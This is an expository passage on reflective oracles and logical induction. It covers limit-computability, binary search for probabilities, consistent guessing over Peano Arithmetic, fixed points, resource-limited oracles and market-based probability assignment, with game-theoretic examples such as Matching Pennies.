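Leike and colleagues compare a limit-computation to an "anytime algorithm", which we can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. If the search's choice at level 10 is final, its answers there are already within 1/1024 of their limits. But we can't confirm that the choice is final, because the search abandons wrong candidates without ever confirming a right one.

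Wyeth and colleagues point out that not every reflective oracle can be approximated even in this way. The cutoff for a program that never halts can be any of uncountably many numbers, but there are only countably many programs that could produce the guesses. For example, the binary digits of the cutoff could encode which programs halt when given a halting oracle. If that reflective oracle were limit-computable, a program with a halting oracle could compute the digits, which the diagonal argument rules out.

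### Reading off a probability

The repeated halving described earlier is a binary search. For a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, the first ten queries go as follows.

| Query | Threshold | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | 1 | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
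| 6 | 0.29688 | 1 | 0.29688 to 0.3125 |
| 7 | 0.30469 | 0 | 0.29688 to 0.30469 |
| 8 | 0.30078 | 0 | 0.29688 to 0.30078 |
| 9 | 0.29883 | 1 | 0.29883 to 0.30078 |
| 10 | 0.29980 | 1 | 0.29980 to 0.30078 |

The interval is now 1/1024 wide. If the probability is exactly one half, the answers may be 1, 0, 0, 0, ... or 0, 1, 1, 1, ..., and both sequences lead to one half.

The search never establishes an exact value, and no other use of the oracle can do so either. Suppose a program C could decide, for every program that always outputs 0 or 1, whether its probability of outputting 1 is exactly one half. We could then write a program N that runs C on N's own code, outputs 1 if C answers yes, and outputs the result of a fair coin flip if C answers no. A yes would make N's probability of outputting 1 equal to 1, and a no would make it one half, so C would be wrong about N in either case.

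A test that is right only 90% of the time leads to the same contradiction, because N could ask the oracle whether C is more likely to return yes than no, and the oracle would have to answer correctly with certainty.

### How strong the oracle is

Because a reflective oracle solves the consistent guessing problem, it can give every sentence of Peano Arithmetic (PA) a truth value without ever creating a contradiction, which no ordinary program can do. The method is to go through the sentences in order and keep a list of those accepted so far:

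1. For a sentence A, write a program that looks for a contradiction in two places at once. One is the axioms and the accepted list together with A, and the other is the same list together with "not A".
2. The program outputs 0 if it finds a contradiction with A first, and 1 if it finds one with "not A" first.
3. Query the oracle about this program at threshold 1/2. Accept A if the answer is 1, and "not A" if it is 0.

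If the list is consistent so far, at most one of the two searches can succeed. If one does, the oracle's answer leads us to accept the other sentence. If neither does, we can safely add either sentence.

This procedure gives a verdict even on the contrarian, which never moves. But a consistent list may contain false sentences, such as "PA is inconsistent", in which case it also contains "the contrarian halts". The verdicts can be wrong only about opponents that never move, because PA proves what every opponent that halts will play.

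Jessica Taylor's *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* answers a question from Aaronson by proving that no program can turn every device for consistent guessing into a halting oracle. Suppose such a program existed. We could then convert any program that uses a halting oracle into one that uses consistent guesses instead. The new program would halt for all consistent guesses if the original halts, and for none otherwise. If a program halts for all consistent guesses, an ordinary search can confirm this, because only finitely many guesses matter. A halting oracle could tell us whether that search succeeds, and therefore whether the original program halts. This is a contradiction, because a halting oracle can't decide whether programs that use a halting oracle halt.

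The low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in the early 1970s, gives a stronger result for some reflective oracles. It applies to searches like the one above, in which a program can check each candidate. It implies that there is a reflective oracle for which a halting oracle for ordinary programs can also decide which programs with the reflective oracle halt. This reflective oracle cannot solve the ordinary halting problem, because programs that use it could then solve their own halting problem, which is impossible.

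Reflective oracles can also find fixed points. A program with the oracle can list all the functions from whole numbers to probabilities that such programs can compute. Ordinary computable functions have no such list, because a program could change the nth function's value at n, for every n, and so compute a function missing from the list. With the oracle, let f(i, n) be the value of the ith function at n, and let g(n) = 1 − f(n, n). Then g is on the list at some number i, so f(i, i) = g(i) = 1 − f(i, i), and f(i, i) is one half.

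The same construction works with any continuous function h that the oracle's programs can compute. If g(n) = h(f(n, n)) is number i on the list, then f(i, i) is a fixed point of h. For h(x) = 1 − x², the fixed point is about 0.618. A function that jumps from 1 to 0 at one half has no fixed point, but this leads to no contradiction because a program with the oracle cannot always tell which side of one half a value is on. In higher dimensions, the argument proves Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the proof is circular because the proof that the oracle exists uses Kakutani's extension of that theorem.

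### An oracle for programs with a time limit

The halting problem is an obstacle only if programs can run without a time limit. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes an oracle that has to be right only about programs that finish quickly and use the same oracle.

Attaching a time limit to each query is not enough to make the oracle computable. A program can write down a very large number in a few steps, so it could query the oracle about a copy of itself with an exponentially longer limit. The copy could do the same, and so on. A chain of quick programs could then find the output of any program that halts, however long it runs, so the oracle would still be uncomputable.

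The post solves this by setting a budget that later calls cannot increase. Every program in a chain of calls, and every query it writes, must stay within the budget. Only finitely many queries then matter, as in the game above, and an ordinary program can compute the answers.

This oracle is still powerful. If a puzzle has 300-bit solutions that are easy to check, a program can guess 300 bits at random and output 1 only if they solve it. When a solution exists, the program outputs 1 with probability at least 2⁻³⁰⁰, so one query at threshold 2⁻³⁰¹ shows whether there is one. The oracle can also carry out long computations that need little memory, because each program can perform a few steps and then query the oracle about a program that continues from there.

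These results are preliminary. According to the post, its author worked them out in about two hours. A commenter wrote that the existence proof did not seem rigorous but that they expected it to go through. They added that an upper bound on the oracle's power would be useful.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to unproved sentences, including sentences about programs. It treats each probability as the market price, between 0 and 1, of a share that is worth 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The procedure sets prices each day while another program gradually publishes the theorems of a proof system such as PA.

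The traders are all the strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time and whose orders change continuously with the prices. The procedure is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. To set each day's prices, the procedure combines finitely many traders, each with a limited budget, into one. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing, whatever the truth is. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and the search ends because each day involves only finitely many sentences.

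The probability a logical inductor assigns to a sentence tends to 1 if the sentence is provable and to 0 if it is refutable. The inductor can also give theorems high probability before anyone could find their proofs. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems, the probability assigned to the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are.

This is relevant to the match between DupocBot(k) and CupodTrollBot(k), where a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates may not fit within k symbols. For each k, the sentence "CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates" is provable, so its price on day k tends to 1 as k grows. For large enough k, a player that relied on prices would therefore expect CupodTrollBot(k) to cooperate, even without a proof. But it would lose DupocBot's protection against exploitation, because a sentence with a price of 0.99 may still be false.

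Logical inductors can also handle questions about themselves. One example is the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below one half". If the price stayed well below one half, the sentence would be true and a trader could profit by buying it, and if the price stayed well above, a trader could profit by selling. The price therefore tends to one half as n grows. Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor does not randomise, so each day's sentence is definitely true or false. Traders cannot exploit this, because they would have to switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly one half, which they cannot do.

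Nobody knows by what date the prices will be close to their limits, and the same is true of the guesses in the search for a reflective oracle. But no trader can make an unlimited profit from the errors in the meantime, whereas an answer in the oracle search can stay completely wrong until the search rejects it.

A player in repeated Matching Pennies could use a logical inductor's price for "the opponent plays heads in round n" as its forecast. If the opponent calculates this price and plays heads exactly when it is below one half, the sentence is equivalent to the one about its own price, so the forecast tends to one half. If both players use logical inductors, however, each sets its prices separately, and the 2016 paper does not prove that the players reach a Nash equilibrium. A reflective oracle guarantees one because the same set of consistent answers determines both players' moves.
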